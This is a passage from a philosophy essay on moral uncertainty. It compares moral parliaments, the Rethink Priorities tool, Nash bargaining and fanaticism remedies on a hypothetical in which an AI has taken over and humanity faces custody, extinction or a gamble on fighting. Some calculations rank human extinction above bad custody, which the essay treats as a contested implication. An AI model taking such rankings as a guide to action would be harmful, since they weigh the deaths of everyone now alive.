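On this view, extinction is the best of the three outcomes, because there is no suffering after it. Bad custody involves 8 × 10¹³ lives. The gamble has a 10% chance of leading to 10¹⁶ lives, or 10¹⁵ in expectation, which is 12.5 times as many. The gamble is therefore worse than bad custody unless a captive's life contains more than 12.5 times as much suffering as a free one. With that assumption, the rankings are:

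| View | Delegates | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 40 | bad custody | gamble | extinction |
| Total | 35 | gamble | extinction | bad custody |
| Negative utilitarian | 25 | extinction | bad custody | gamble |

The parliament prefers bad custody to the gamble by 65 votes to 35, the gamble to extinction by 75 to 25, and extinction to bad custody by 60 to 40. These majorities form a cycle, and people actually hold the views that produce it.

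The outcome then depends on the order of the votes, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the parliament first compares extinction with bad custody and then compares the winner with the gamble, it chooses the gamble. If it starts with bad custody and the gamble, it chooses extinction. If it starts with the gamble and extinction, it chooses bad custody.

The circle exists only if no view has more than half of the delegates, so if negative utilitarians have only 5%, each of the other two views must have between 45% and 50%. If captives suffered five times as much as free people, the circle would exist for any chance of victory between 4% and 50%. Above 50%, the person-affecting delegates would favour the gamble, which would then win every vote. Below 4%, the gamble would also win every vote, because the negative utilitarians would prefer it to custody as a nearly certain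 route to extinction. If custody were good, the total-view delegates would prefer it to extinction, and at a 10% chance of victory custody would beat both alternatives.

Newberry and Ord say that the parliament could avoid such problems by settling every choice of a person's life in one enormous decision, but nobody could work out what it would decide. They recommend calling the parliament only for particular decisions with serious moral stakes. This leaves the circles in place, and they think avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting intransitivity.

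### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities' software turns the parliament into a calculator for charitable giving. Users choose *worldviews*, which combine a moral theory with an attitude to risk, and give each a number of delegates. The tool scores hypothetical projects on each worldview and recommends how to divide a budget. It offers eight methods, which Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues describe in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. Three are voting rules:

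- In approval voting, delegates approve every allocation whose value is above a threshold, and the one with the most approvals wins.
- In Borda voting, delegates give more points to projects they rank higher, and the highest total wins.
- In ranked choice voting, the project with the fewest first-choice votes drops out and its votes pass to those delegates' next choices, until one project has a majority.

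The other methods are MEC, My Favourite Theory, maximin (choosing what is best for the least satisfied worldview), Nash bargaining and a "moral marketplace", in which each worldview spends its own share of the money. Proportional chances voting isn't among them.

The voting rules produce different winners in the 40–35–25 parliament. Ranked choice eliminates extinction, and its 25 votes pass to bad custody, which beats the gamble by 65 to 35. Borda voting, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, gives the gamble 110 points, bad custody 105 and extinction 85. It therefore selects the gamble, which has a 90% chance of killing everyone, although 65 of the 100 delegates prefer bad custody to it. Approval voting selects bad custody if delegates approve only their first choices, and the gamble if they approve their top two.

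Rethink Priorities used its moral parliament tool to evaluate the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. The tool gives each project a *scale*, the value it would probably create if it succeeded and one cared about everything it achieved. By default, the fund's scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, the fund still did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the scale by ten, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured the fund, but approval voting did not. The change made no difference to the person-affecting worldview, which gives no weight to the size of the future.

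Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism community as a parliament in which about two thirds of the delegates were utilitarian. My Favourite Theory and MEC strongly favoured projects against global catastrophes, though MEC also gave some money to shrimp welfare. Ranked choice voting gave all the money to shrimp welfare. Approval voting, Nash bargaining and the moral marketplace spread it across several causes.

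These results are better evidence about the voting methods than about extinction. Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly so that each worldview's ranking of projects would look intuitive, and it acknowledges that the future the Cassandra Fund protects could be long and happy or short and miserable. In *AMA Rethink Priorities Worldview Investigation Team*, a team member says that the recommendations change a lot with the choice of method, and thinks the right method depends on what kind of community people want to be. That may help a foundation whose staff disagree, but it gives little guidance to one person unsure whether bad custody is worse than extinction.

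## What would the theories agree on if they bargained?

In a moral parliament with 90 person-affecting delegates and 10 total-view delegates, bad custody beats extinction by 90 votes to 10, however many people would suffer under it. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves take another approach to moral uncertainty, using bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how people divide the gains from an agreement. Each theory has one imaginary representative, and the representatives bargain instead of voting. The more credence a theory has, the stronger its representative's bargaining position.

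The philosophers who developed this approach have not endorsed it. In a 2019 draft, they tentatively judged it worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). The published paper, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, calls it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to MEC.

### The Nash solution

The representatives can agree on any available option, or on a lottery between options. What they will accept depends on the *disagreement point*, the outcome that follows if the talks fail. Let u₁(A) be the value of option A on the first theory, d₁ the value of the disagreement point on that theory, and p₁ the credence in it. With two theories, the *Nash product* of A is

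N(A) = (u₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(A) − d₂)^p₂.

The *Nash bargaining solution* is the option or lottery with the highest product of the two representatives' gains over the disagreement point. Neither representative accepts anything worse than that point.

Suppose option A is worth 1 on one theory and 0 on another, option C is worth the reverse, and a compromise B is worth 0.7 on both. The disagreement point is worth 0 on both. With equal credences, B has a product of 0.7 and a coin toss between A and C has a product of 0.5. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves show that B is the bargaining solution at any credence between 30% and 70%. At 90% credence in the theory that favours A, the bargaining solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B.

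The method needs no common scale. If we multiplied every value on the total view by a million, the products of all options would grow by the same factor, so the same option would still have the highest product. The exchange rate *k* between the two views, which matters so much under MEC, therefore has no effect. It also doesn't matter how finely we divide theories. Two identical theories with 30% credence each contribute the same as one theory with 60%, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

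Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, whereas MEC averages the gains themselves. On a logarithmic scale, doubling a gain of one life counts as much as doubling a gain of a trillion. Very large gains therefore have much less influence than they do under MEC.

### What happens if the talks fail?

If wage negotiations fail, there may be a strike, and both sides can estimate its cost. Nothing comparable happens when one person is unsure between two moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves accept this and suggest looking for a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results. They consider several:

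- The *worst-case point* gives each theory the lowest value that any available option has on that theory. These values may come from different options.
- The *random dictator point* is what each theory can expect from the random dictator lottery, with chances equal to the credences.
- An *outside point* does not depend on the theories' rankings. It could be whatever would happen if the person did nothing.

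Take the choice between bad custody and extinction, with 90% credence in the person-affecting view and 10% in the total view. At the worst-case point, the person-affecting representative gets 0, the value of extinction, and the total-view representative gets −8 × 10¹², the value of bad custody. If the representatives agree on a lottery with a probability *q* of extinction, its Nash product is

((1 − *q*) × 4 × 10⁹)^0.9 × (*q* × 8 × 10¹²)^0.1.

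The two large numbers scale the product by the same factor for every *q*, so the product is highest where (1 − *q*)^0.9 × *q*^0.1 is highest, which is at *q* = 0.1. The representatives therefore agree on a 10% chance that everyone dies.

This is the random dictator lottery, and Cotton-Barratt and Greaves prove that the Nash bargaining solution always matches it when there are two opposed options and the disagreement point is the worst case. Using the random dictator lottery as the disagreement point gives the same answer, since neither representative can do better without making the other worse off. If the descendants lived at −1 instead of −0.1, the chance of extinction would still be 10%. Stakes can affect the result only when there are more than two options, because the Nash product can then reflect how much a theory prefers one option to another compared with a third.

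**Could the representatives agree on certain extinction?** Cotton-Barratt and Greaves derive a general condition under which bargaining selects the option that the less credible theory favours. With *c* as the credence in the total view, extinction is certain when

*c* / (1 − *c*) > (4 × 10⁹ / *x*) × (*y* / 8 × 10¹²).

Here *x* is how much worse the disagreement point is than extinction on the person-affecting view, and *y* is the same difference on the total view. As *x* shrinks to zero, the right-hand side grows without limit. So the representatives agree on certain extinction only if failing to agree would be worse than extinction for the people now alive.

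How much worse depends on what failure would mean on the total view. If it would be as bad as bad custody, *y* is 8 × 10¹², and at 10% credence *x* must be above 3.6 × 10¹⁰. That would mean a life at −4.5 for everyone now alive, which is far worse than never having existed. If failure would instead mean a painful extinction, the pain would affect only people now alive, so *x* and *y* would be equal and cancel out. Extinction would then be certain at any credence in the total view above 0.05%, the same threshold as under MEC with content-based matching. Even below that threshold, custody would have only a tiny chance, because the total-view representative would rather accept a painful extinction than a substantial risk of trillions of bad lives.

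When two theories rank two options in opposite orders, a disagreement point set from outside, such as the result of doing nothing, can decide the outcome without any bargaining. After a takeover, doing nothing would presumably mean staying in custody. The person-affecting representative would then refuse any chance of extinction, and the outcome would be bad custody even at 99% credence in the total view. If doing nothing instead meant a painless death for everyone, the total-view representative would refuse any chance of bad custody, and everyone would die even at 99% credence in the person-affecting view.

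**Good custody or a gamble.** Extinction works better as a disagreement point here, because both views rank good custody and the gamble above it. In the gamble that the moral parliament voted on, fighting gives a 10% chance of human control. If *q* is the probability of fighting, the person-affecting representative gains 4 × 10⁹ − *q* × 3.2 × 10⁹, and the total-view representative gains 4 × 10¹³ + *q* × 9.6 × 10¹⁴. At 10% credence in the total view, the credence-weighted product of these gains is highest when *q* is 8.75%, so the representatives agree on about a 9% chance of fighting. Using the worst case as the disagreement point would give 10%.

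With extinction as the disagreement point, the chance of victory affects the agreement:

| Chance of victory | Agreed probability of fighting, at 10% credence in the total view |
|---|---|
| below 3.7% | 0 |
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 40% | 49% |
| above 45% | 100% |

The upper limit of 45% is also the threshold for MEC with equal ranges, because at that limit the Nash product and equal ranges both weigh each view's gains and losses relative to the gap between extinction and human control. Under content-based matching, the threshold was 0.4%.

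### Custody without descendants

Besides extinction and bad custody, a third outcome may be possible, in which people live out their lives in custody and have no children. If childlessness makes custody worth a twentieth less to them, this outcome is worth 3.8 × 10⁹ on both views, because there are no descendants to include under the total view.

| Outcome | Person-affecting view | Total view |
|---|---|---|
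| Bad custody | 4 × 10⁹ | about −8 × 10¹² |
| Custody without descendants | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁹ |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

Childless custody is better than extinction on both views, so extinction is now dominated. The views still differ on whether there should be descendants. Having them is better by 2 × 10⁸ on the person-affecting view, while having none is better by about 8 × 10¹² on the total view.

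If the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome among all three options, childless custody wins at any credence in the total view of 5% or more. The person-affecting representative gets 0 at that point, so childless custody gives it 95% of its largest possible gain. The total-view representative gets all of its largest possible gain. At 10% credence, childless custody wins as long as childlessness reduces the value of custody to people by no more than a tenth.

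If the worst-case point covers only undominated options, it excludes extinction, and the person-affecting representative's worst case becomes childless custody, which is worth 3.8 × 10⁹. The representatives again bargain over two opposed options, and they agree on a lottery with a 90% chance of bad custody with descendants and a 10% chance of childless custody.

Keeping extinction among the options makes it work like a threat. Neither representative would choose extinction over childless custody, but the person-affecting representative accepts childlessness because the talks could otherwise end in extinction, which it considers far worse.

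Cotton-Barratt and Greaves give a reason to ignore dominated options. In their example, a grant-maker has applications for cash transfers, a vegan leafleting programme and the eradication of a disease. A fourth applicant wants to inject rats with random chemicals, which no theory the grant-maker takes seriously would favour. The choice among the first three should surely not depend on whether the fourth application arrived. The principle is plausible, but applying it here means accepting a 90% chance of 80 trillion slightly bad lives to spare people now alive a 5% loss.

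MEC with content-based matching favours childless custody at any credence in the total view above about 1 in 40,000. With equal ranges, MEC's choice again depends on which options are listed. At 10% credence in the total view, it favours childless custody if all three options set the ranges, and bad custody if only the two undominated options do. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves reach the same conclusion about their grant-making case, so this dependence is not a weakness specific to bargaining.

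| Rule, at 10% credence in the total view | Bad custody or extinction | Good custody or the gamble | All three outcomes, including childless custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, worst case over all options | 10% chance of extinction | 10% chance of the gamble | childless custody |
| Bargaining, worst case over undominated options | 10% chance of extinction | 10% chance of the gamble | 90% bad custody, 10% childless custody |
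| Bargaining, random dictator | 10% chance of extinction | 10% chance of the gamble | 90% bad custody, 10% childless custody |
| Bargaining, extinction if talks fail | extinction, because no deal is possible | 9% chance of the gamble | childless custody |
| MEC with content-based matching | extinction | gamble | childless custody |

Childless custody is a real compromise only if the captors allow it and people accept it. Forced sterilisation would be a serious wrong on many moral theories, and neither column of values includes it.

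### Theories as owners in a market

Kaczmarek and colleagues model their disagreement point on markets. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the credence in that theory. If the representatives can't agree on a contract, each spends their own share as they like. This default is the proportional split of donations that Kaczmarek and colleagues favour. Credence already determines the shares, so the formula gives each gain the same exponent.

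Contracts matter when the representatives would otherwise cancel out each other's efforts. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor with equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Without a contract, the utilitarian representative would fund fertility treatment and the anti-natalist one would fund contraception, and together they would achieve nothing. Both think malaria nets are better than nothing, so they agree to spend everything on nets, although neither ranks nets first.

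For options that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a lottery in which each theory's representative has a chance of winning equal to the credence in that theory. Before the draw, the representatives can sign contracts about what the winner will do. In one example, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. The decision-maker has equal credence in a theory that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Tossing a coin to choose the winner has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so the representatives sign a contract to do that.

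No such contract is possible between bad custody and extinction. With 90% credence in the person-affecting view, the lottery leaves a 10% chance of extinction. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss the same odds in a trolley problem, where someone with 10% credence that it is right to push a man in front of a trolley might push him if the draw came out that way. One of the three finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version that only pretends to hold the lottery, as proportional chances voting does, and picks the option most likely to win. Like the parliament, this version chooses bad custody over extinction and good custody over the gamble.

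Adding childless custody as an option does not produce a contract. The total-view representative would now choose childless custody instead of extinction if it won the draw. The person-affecting representative can therefore expect 0.9 × 4 × 10⁹ + 0.1 × 3.8 × 10⁹ = 3.98 × 10⁹ from the draw, so it refuses a contract for childless custody, which offers only 3.8 × 10⁹. The most likely outcome of the draw is bad custody with descendants.

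The person-affecting representative would accept a compromise that only slightly reduces the value of custody to existing people. Suppose the captors would let people have far fewer children. This would cut the loss on the total view from 8 × 10¹² to 10¹² and lower the value to existing people from 4 × 10⁹ to 3.99 × 10⁹. Both representatives would do better than under the draw, so they could agree to it. But at 90% credence, the person-affecting representative accepts only compromises that reduce the value of custody to existing people by less than 0.5%.

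Lloyd, one of the same philosophers, gave an earlier version of this idea in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. It uses similar shares and tickets but rejects the Nash solution. The Nash solution requires every theory to rank lotteries by their expected value on some scale, and some moral theories avoid risk in ways that don't fit this requirement. The Nash solution can also put cautious theories at a disadvantage. In Lloyd's example, a donor has 60% credence in a risk-averse theory and 40% in one that isn't risk-averse. With a random dictator as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the risk-averse theory only half the money, because its representative accepts a smaller share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. A person-affecting view that was especially averse to the risk of everyone dying could lose influence in the same way.

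In Lloyd's alternative, each representative lists their favourite outcomes and keeps adding less preferred ones until some outcome is on every list. The procedure considers only outcomes that every representative finds at least as good as the disagreement point. Neither certain custody nor certain extinction meets this condition, so the representatives fall back on the draw.

### Trading one decision for another

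Bargaining can take account of stakes when representatives negotiate over several decisions at once. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a budget either to homeless people or to preventing extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters much more than the killing, and a common-sense theory, on which the reverse is true. If the representatives bargain over each decision separately, Jenny should toss a coin for each. If they bargain over both together, she should let the two die and give the money to preventing extinction, so that each representative gets their way on the decision that matters more on their theory.

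The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose a government is making plans for two equally likely emergencies. In the first, an AI offers good custody and fighting has a 10% chance of victory. In the second, the government can choose only between bad custody and extinction. The stakes in each are:

| Emergency | Person-affecting view | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| Good custody or the gamble | 3.2 × 10⁹ in favour of custody | 9.6 × 10¹⁴ in favour of the gamble |
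| Bad custody or extinction | 4 × 10⁹ in favour of custody | 8 × 10¹² in favour of extinction |

At 10% credence in the total view, if the representatives bargain over each emergency separately, starting from the worst-case point, they agree to a 10% chance of fighting in the first and a 10% chance of extinction in the second. But on the total view, the stakes in the first are 120 times those in the second. If the representatives bargain over both at once, they agree to a 22.5% chance of fighting in the first and always accept custody in the second. The person-affecting representative does exactly as well as under separate bargains, and the total-view representative's expected gain more than doubles.

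Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, suggests that such trades keep the stronger side from simply imposing its will. A representative who forced through a trivial preference today would find the other side uncooperative later, when more was at stake. This reasoning is weak after a takeover, because extinction would leave nothing to trade and people in custody would have lost most of the power that the representatives could bargain over. If the stronger side has no reason to hold back, bargaining works like My Favourite Theory, and the person-affecting representative insists on bad custody.

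Cotton-Barratt and Greaves object that the result of bargaining depends on how one groups decisions. In principle, one could bargain over a whole life's decisions at once, but nobody could calculate the result, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. MEC avoids this problem if the theories agree that the decisions are separate and if the common scale stays fixed. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that MEC has a similar problem if it rescales the theories for each set of options.

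They reply that the right bundle is the set of plans a person can decide on at the time. Jenny should decide her two questions together because she easily can, but nobody has to settle every choice of a lifetime in one decision, because nobody can. The reply is reasonable for Jenny, but it makes the outcome after a takeover depend on when people start to plan. A government that plans for both emergencies in advance would never choose extinction in the second. One that first thinks about the matter when bad custody is imminent would bargain over that choice separately, which gives extinction a 10% chance.

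### Bargains between possible universes

The cryptographer Wei Dai has used trades of this kind to raise a puzzle about moral parliaments. He imagines Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Neither knows whether the universe can support almost unlimited computation, and hence almost unlimited life, or only about 10¹²⁰ operations. Tom would gladly promise Eve his entire $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, in return for $100,000 if it turns out to be large, because extra money is worth enormously more to him in a large universe.

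Delegates in a moral parliament would make the same deal. Those who cared about the far future would trade influence in a small universe for more influence in a large one. Physicists' best guess is now that the universe is the small kind. A person whose parliament had made the deal earlier should therefore give almost no weight to the far future today, even though 10¹²⁰ operations are enough for a vast number of lives. Dai still cared about those lives and wondered whether he should stop.

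The puzzle matters for custody because the value of human control depends on how large humanity's future could be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity could never leave Earth, which would make human control worth 10¹⁶ lives on the total view, and a 50% chance that it could settle space, which would make human control worth 10²⁴. The choice is between good custody and a gamble with a 10% chance of victory. On the total view, about 100 million times as much is at stake if settlement is possible, while the stakes on the person-affecting view are the same either way.

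Suppose we have 10% credence in the total view. If the theories bargained separately over the case where humanity can leave Earth and the case where it can't, fighting would get a 10% chance in each. In a single bargain over both cases, starting from the worst-case point, the total view's representative gives up all influence in the case where humanity can't leave Earth. In return, the chance of fighting rises to 20% in the case where it can. If people later learned that space settlement was impossible, they would have to surrender, even though 10¹⁶ lives would still be at stake.

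Forbidding such deals would sometimes lead a person to follow a plan that every theory they take seriously ranks below another available plan. Avoiding this is one of the main reasons to favor bargaining.

Lloyd allows deals but limits how long they bind, arguing that "the dead hand of her past evidence" should not govern a decision maker. What a person should do now depends on the contract the representatives would have signed if they had known what the person knows now. In one of Lloyd's examples, a theory's representative gives up influence today as insurance against a future choice that has a 20% chance of arising. In return, the contract assigns the representative's preferred project about 75 of the 100 units of money in the later choice. If the choice arises, Lloyd thinks the person should spend only about 55 units on the project, because the representatives would have agreed to that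 amount if they had known the choice was coming. Lloyd also thinks a contract should lose force when a person loses confidence in the theory that benefits from it.

This rule solves Dai's puzzle. Once people learn that humanity can't leave Earth, the total-view representative can no longer trade for influence in a larger future and gets back the 10% chance. But the rule also undoes the government's agreement about the two emergencies. When bad custody is imminent and the other emergency has not happened, well-informed representatives would have had nothing to exchange, so the 10% chance of extinction returns. A deal holds only if both decisions arise, which is unlikely when one concerns a takeover that permanently ends human control.

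### Splitting is not the same as gambling

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves argue that bargaining, which appeals partly because it seems to favour compromise, often favours the wrong kind. In their example, James is torn between giving to the poor and giving to animals, and each of his theories values every extra pound given to a cause as much as the last. If he has 60% credence in the theory that favours the poor, the Nash solution is to split the money 60 to 40. But a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to the poor and a 40% chance of giving everything to animals has the same Nash product, because each theory assigns the lottery and the split the same expected value. Most people who want to split their donations would not be equally happy with the lottery.

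The equivalence is harder to accept when everyone's life depends on the draw. When the options are bad custody and extinction, bargaining from the worst-case point gives a 90% chance of custody and a 10% chance that everyone dies. An alternative could guarantee that everyone now alive lives in custody at 0.45 instead of 0.5, with a tenth fewer descendants. On both views, it has the same expected value as the lottery, so the Nash product is also the same. Yet many people would see the alternative as a moderate compromise and the lottery as reckless.

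Cotton-Barratt and Greaves consider a defence of drawing lots. If thousands of donors each drew lots, their combined donations would come close to a 60 to 40 split. They reply that this coordinates many people but does not tell one uncertain person what to do. The defence would not apply to custody in any case, because humanity's fate would depend on a single draw.

The second version of the marketplace avoids the draw by always choosing the most likely option. But in a choice between bad custody and extinction, it would ignore the stakes, as the parliament's vote does.

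## Does the objection from fanaticism change the verdict?

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves think the most plausible reason to prefer bargaining to maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) concerns *fanaticism*. A rule is fanatical when it lets a tiny probability or credence decide a choice because the value attached to it is enormous. Their example is Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She reads that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, more than a billion for every human. Given that number, even her very small credence that insects can suffer makes helping them better in expectation than anything else she could work on, so she spends almost all her time, money and energy on it.

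Greaves and Ord discuss a purer case, *Pascal's mugging*, which they adapt from Bostrom. An unarmed mugger asks for the victim's wallet and claims to have secret powers that can repay the victim with any finite amount of value the victim names. The victim must give this claim some credence, however small, so if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Greaves and Ord think this is the wrong answer.

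Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can give verdicts on custody that look fanatical. Under MEC, someone who is 99% sure that only people alive today matter must still rank extinction above bad custody, and someone with 10% credence in the total view must give up good custody for a 0.5% chance of human control.

### Low credence and low probability

The mugging depends on doubt about a fact, whether the mugger has secret powers, while overpowering depends on doubt about a moral theory. A person can be certain of the total view but doubt that humanity has a long future, or know exactly how the future will go but doubt that future people count. Expected value treats both kinds of doubt alike, as probabilities, and multiplies them when they occur together.

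The only uncertainty in the choice between bad custody and extinction is moral, because the running example treats both outcomes as certain. For someone with 1% credence in the total view, that 1% is the only small probability in the calculation.

Fighting for human control involves both kinds. With 10% credence in the total view and a 0.5% chance of victory, the probability that the total view is true and humans win is 0.05%, and MEC still favours fighting. If human control were worth 10²⁴ lives, MEC would favour fighting even with a chance of victory of only about one in 25 billion. The case for risking everyone's life would then rest on a combined probability of about one in 250 billion. A large enough possible population can make up for any drop in probability.

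Settling the moral question would not prevent fanaticism, because someone certain of the total view would also fight at a 0.4% chance of victory. Fanaticism about custody therefore has two sources, unlikely moral theories and unlikely futures, and a remedy that limits only the influence of unlikely theories does not address the second.

### Greaves and Ord's defence

Greaves and Ord accept that overpowering sometimes discredits a rule. For example, a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not decide what anyone does. They also allow that Pascal's mugging may show that expected utility theory fails when probabilities are extremely low and stakes extremely high. But people sensibly insure their homes even if they think the chance of ever claiming is well under 1%, so any repair should preserve the theory's verdicts in ordinary low-probability cases.

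They then ask whether the total view overpowers other theories in a way that is more like insurance or more like the mugging, and they give two reasons for saying insurance. First, their 1% minimum for credence in the total view and its close relatives is far above any reasonable credence that burning cats is good, which should be well under 0.0001%. Second, the total view's recommendations in their scenarios are "not actively repugnant", since they at most overturn mild preferences under other theories.

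The point about credence carries over to custody. A sizeable minority of specialists accept the total view, and it is a natural extension of a plausible view about populations of fixed size. The stakes in the running example are also within the range of ordinary insurance. On the common scale, bad custody is 2,000 times as bad on the total view as it is good on the person-affecting view. Ranking extinction higher at 1% credence in the total view is like paying a £200 premium to cover a 1% chance of losing a £400,000 house. Credence in the asymmetric views also supports ranking extinction higher, since they too rank custody that is certain to be bad below extinction.

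This part of the defence has a limit, because the longer bad custody lasts, the less credence the total view needs to rank extinction higher. If the captives' descendants lived at −0.1 for 500 million years, which is half the time Earth may stay habitable, a credence of one in a million would be enough. Greaves and Ord make a similar concession about the Repugnant Conclusion. MEC implies something very close to it at any nonzero credence in the total view, and they think this may be much closer to Pascal's mugging than to home insurance.

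The point about repugnance is much weaker. In Greaves and Ord's extinction-risk scenario, the total view implies that each person now alive should give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. In the choice between bad custody and extinction, the total view ranks the deaths of eight billion people as the better outcome. Each of them would lose half a good life, about 500 times the sacrifice in the scenario, and on the person-affecting view no outcome in the example is worse than extinction. Greaves and Ord also rely on the common intuition that human extinction would be very bad. That intuition supports the total view's recommendation in their scenario but counts against it here.

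MEC's defenders have two replies. First, the ranking covers only outcomes and does not permit anyone to kill the captives. That helps, but many people will find the ranking itself repugnant, even if nobody acts on it. Second, the opposite ranking is also hard to accept, because it tolerates 80 trillion lives worse than never existing for the sake of eight billion half-good ones. The comparison with burning cats therefore fails, since that case has no competing consideration of similar weight. Even so, Greaves and Ord admit that it does not seem unreasonable to treat their main results as a reason to reject MEC, and bad custody makes that reaction easier to understand.

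The gamble is hard to defend on this point too, because the person-affecting view gives a strong reason against accepting a 99.5% chance that everyone dies.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest remedy is to ignore any theory whose credence falls below a cut-off. If the total view has 1% credence, a cut-off below 1% leaves the verdict unchanged, and one above 1% would be hard to justify. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and calls treating such chances as zero clearly foolish.

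Whether a cut-off excludes a view also depends on how finely one divides that view. With a 1% cut-off, someone with 10% credence in the total view would ignore it entirely if they divided it into 20 versions with 0.5% each. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) find the same fault in ignoring unlikely outcomes in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A 50% chance of ten more happy years can be counted as one likely outcome or as a great many unlikely ones, because the years could go in many slightly different ways.

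They describe, but do not endorse, a better version called *tail discounting*. It ranks an option's possible results from worst to best, sets aside a small slice of probability at each end, and averages the rest. The results in those slices are used only to break ties.

Tail discounting can cover moral and factual doubt together. Here, each combination of a theory and an outcome counts as one possible result, valued on the scale that gives a present life the same value on both views. If the rule ignores 0.1% of the probability at each end, extinction outranks bad custody when credence in the total view is above 0.15%, up from 0.05% without discounting. Someone with 1% credence in the total view would still rank extinction above bad custody.

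The gamble changes more, because the probability that matters is the credence multiplied by the chance of victory. However valuable human control might be, the chance of victory must be greater than the size of the slice divided by the credence in the total view:

| Probability set aside at each end | Human control worth 10¹⁶, 10% credence | Human control worth 10¹⁶, 1% credence | Human control worth 10²⁴, 10% credence | Human control worth 10²⁴, 1% credence |
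|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1 in 25 billion | 1 in 25 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 10.4% | 1% | 10% |

Each cell shows the chance of victory that would justify giving up good custody. Even a very small slice removes the most extreme results. For people with little credence in the total view, a slice of one in 1,000 raises the required chance from 0.4% to about 10%.

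But the remedy creates a sudden jump. With a slice of one in 1,000, 1% credence and a future of 10²⁴ lives, a 10.1% chance of victory justifies fighting, but a 9.9% chance does not, even if the future were a trillion times larger. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, and add that a rule of this kind still recommends long shots just above its threshold, which are hardly less objectionable than those just below it.

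### Limiting how much can be at stake

Another remedy is to *bound* choiceworthiness, so that no outcome can be better or worse than some limit. At 1% credence in the total view, bad custody outranks extinction only if the total view's losses cannot exceed about 4 × 10¹¹. Losses would reach that limit after 500 centuries, so the suffering in the remaining 9,500 centuries would have to count for nothing. At 10% credence, suffering would have to stop counting after 50 centuries. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on badness, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad.

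A limit on goodness is easier to believe, though its implications are still odd. Someone with 10% credence in the total view would require a 25% chance of victory only if the value of human control were capped at about 1.6 × 10¹⁴. In the running example, free people would reach that total after 16 million of their billion years, and good lives after that would add nothing.

If the same limit applies to good and bad value, lowering it changes the verdict on the gamble long before it changes the ranking of bad custody against extinction. With a limit of 10¹² each way, good custody and human control both reach the ceiling, so they are equally good on the total view. Someone with 10% credence in that view would then need a 97% chance of victory to fight. Yet extinction would still outrank bad custody for anyone with more than 0.4% credence in the total view.

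The total view sets no bound on value, so a person who adds one has adopted a different theory, and probably still has some credence in the original. If they start with 10% credence in the total view and move nine tenths of it to the bounded version, the remaining 1% is still enough to rank extinction above bad custody.

Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this. They call a theory *reckless* if, for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, it ranks a large enough prize at that probability above the sure benefit. Their proof assumes expected utility theory and respect for agreement between theories, much as Riedener's does. These conditions make a person's utility function a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so any credence in a reckless theory makes the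 person reckless. The proof doesn't assume any particular way of comparing stakes between theories, so choosing a different scale only changes how large the prize must be.

### Normalising and bargaining

Equalising the theories' ranges reverses both MEC verdicts, but the protection lasts only as long as one recalculates the scale for each new choice.

A government might fix the scale once, when it thinks human control is worth 10¹⁶ lives, so that one unit on the total view counts for about 1/1,250,000 of a unit on the person-affecting view. If it then learns that settling space is possible and human control is worth 10²⁴ lives, MEC on the fixed scale favours fighting even when the chance of success is one in 22 million. Recalculating the ranges would raise the required chance back to about 45%, but only by making each future life count 100 million times less than before.

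| Remedy | Credence in the total view above which extinction outranks bad custody | Chance of victory needed to give up good custody, at 10% credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Tail discounting, 0.1% at each end | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| Total view limited to 10¹² either way | 0.4% | 97% |
| Equal ranges, three outcomes | 99.8% | 45% |

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves judge bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC, but not immune to it. With 1% credence in the total view, bargaining from the worst-case point still gives a 1% chance of extinction instead of bad custody.

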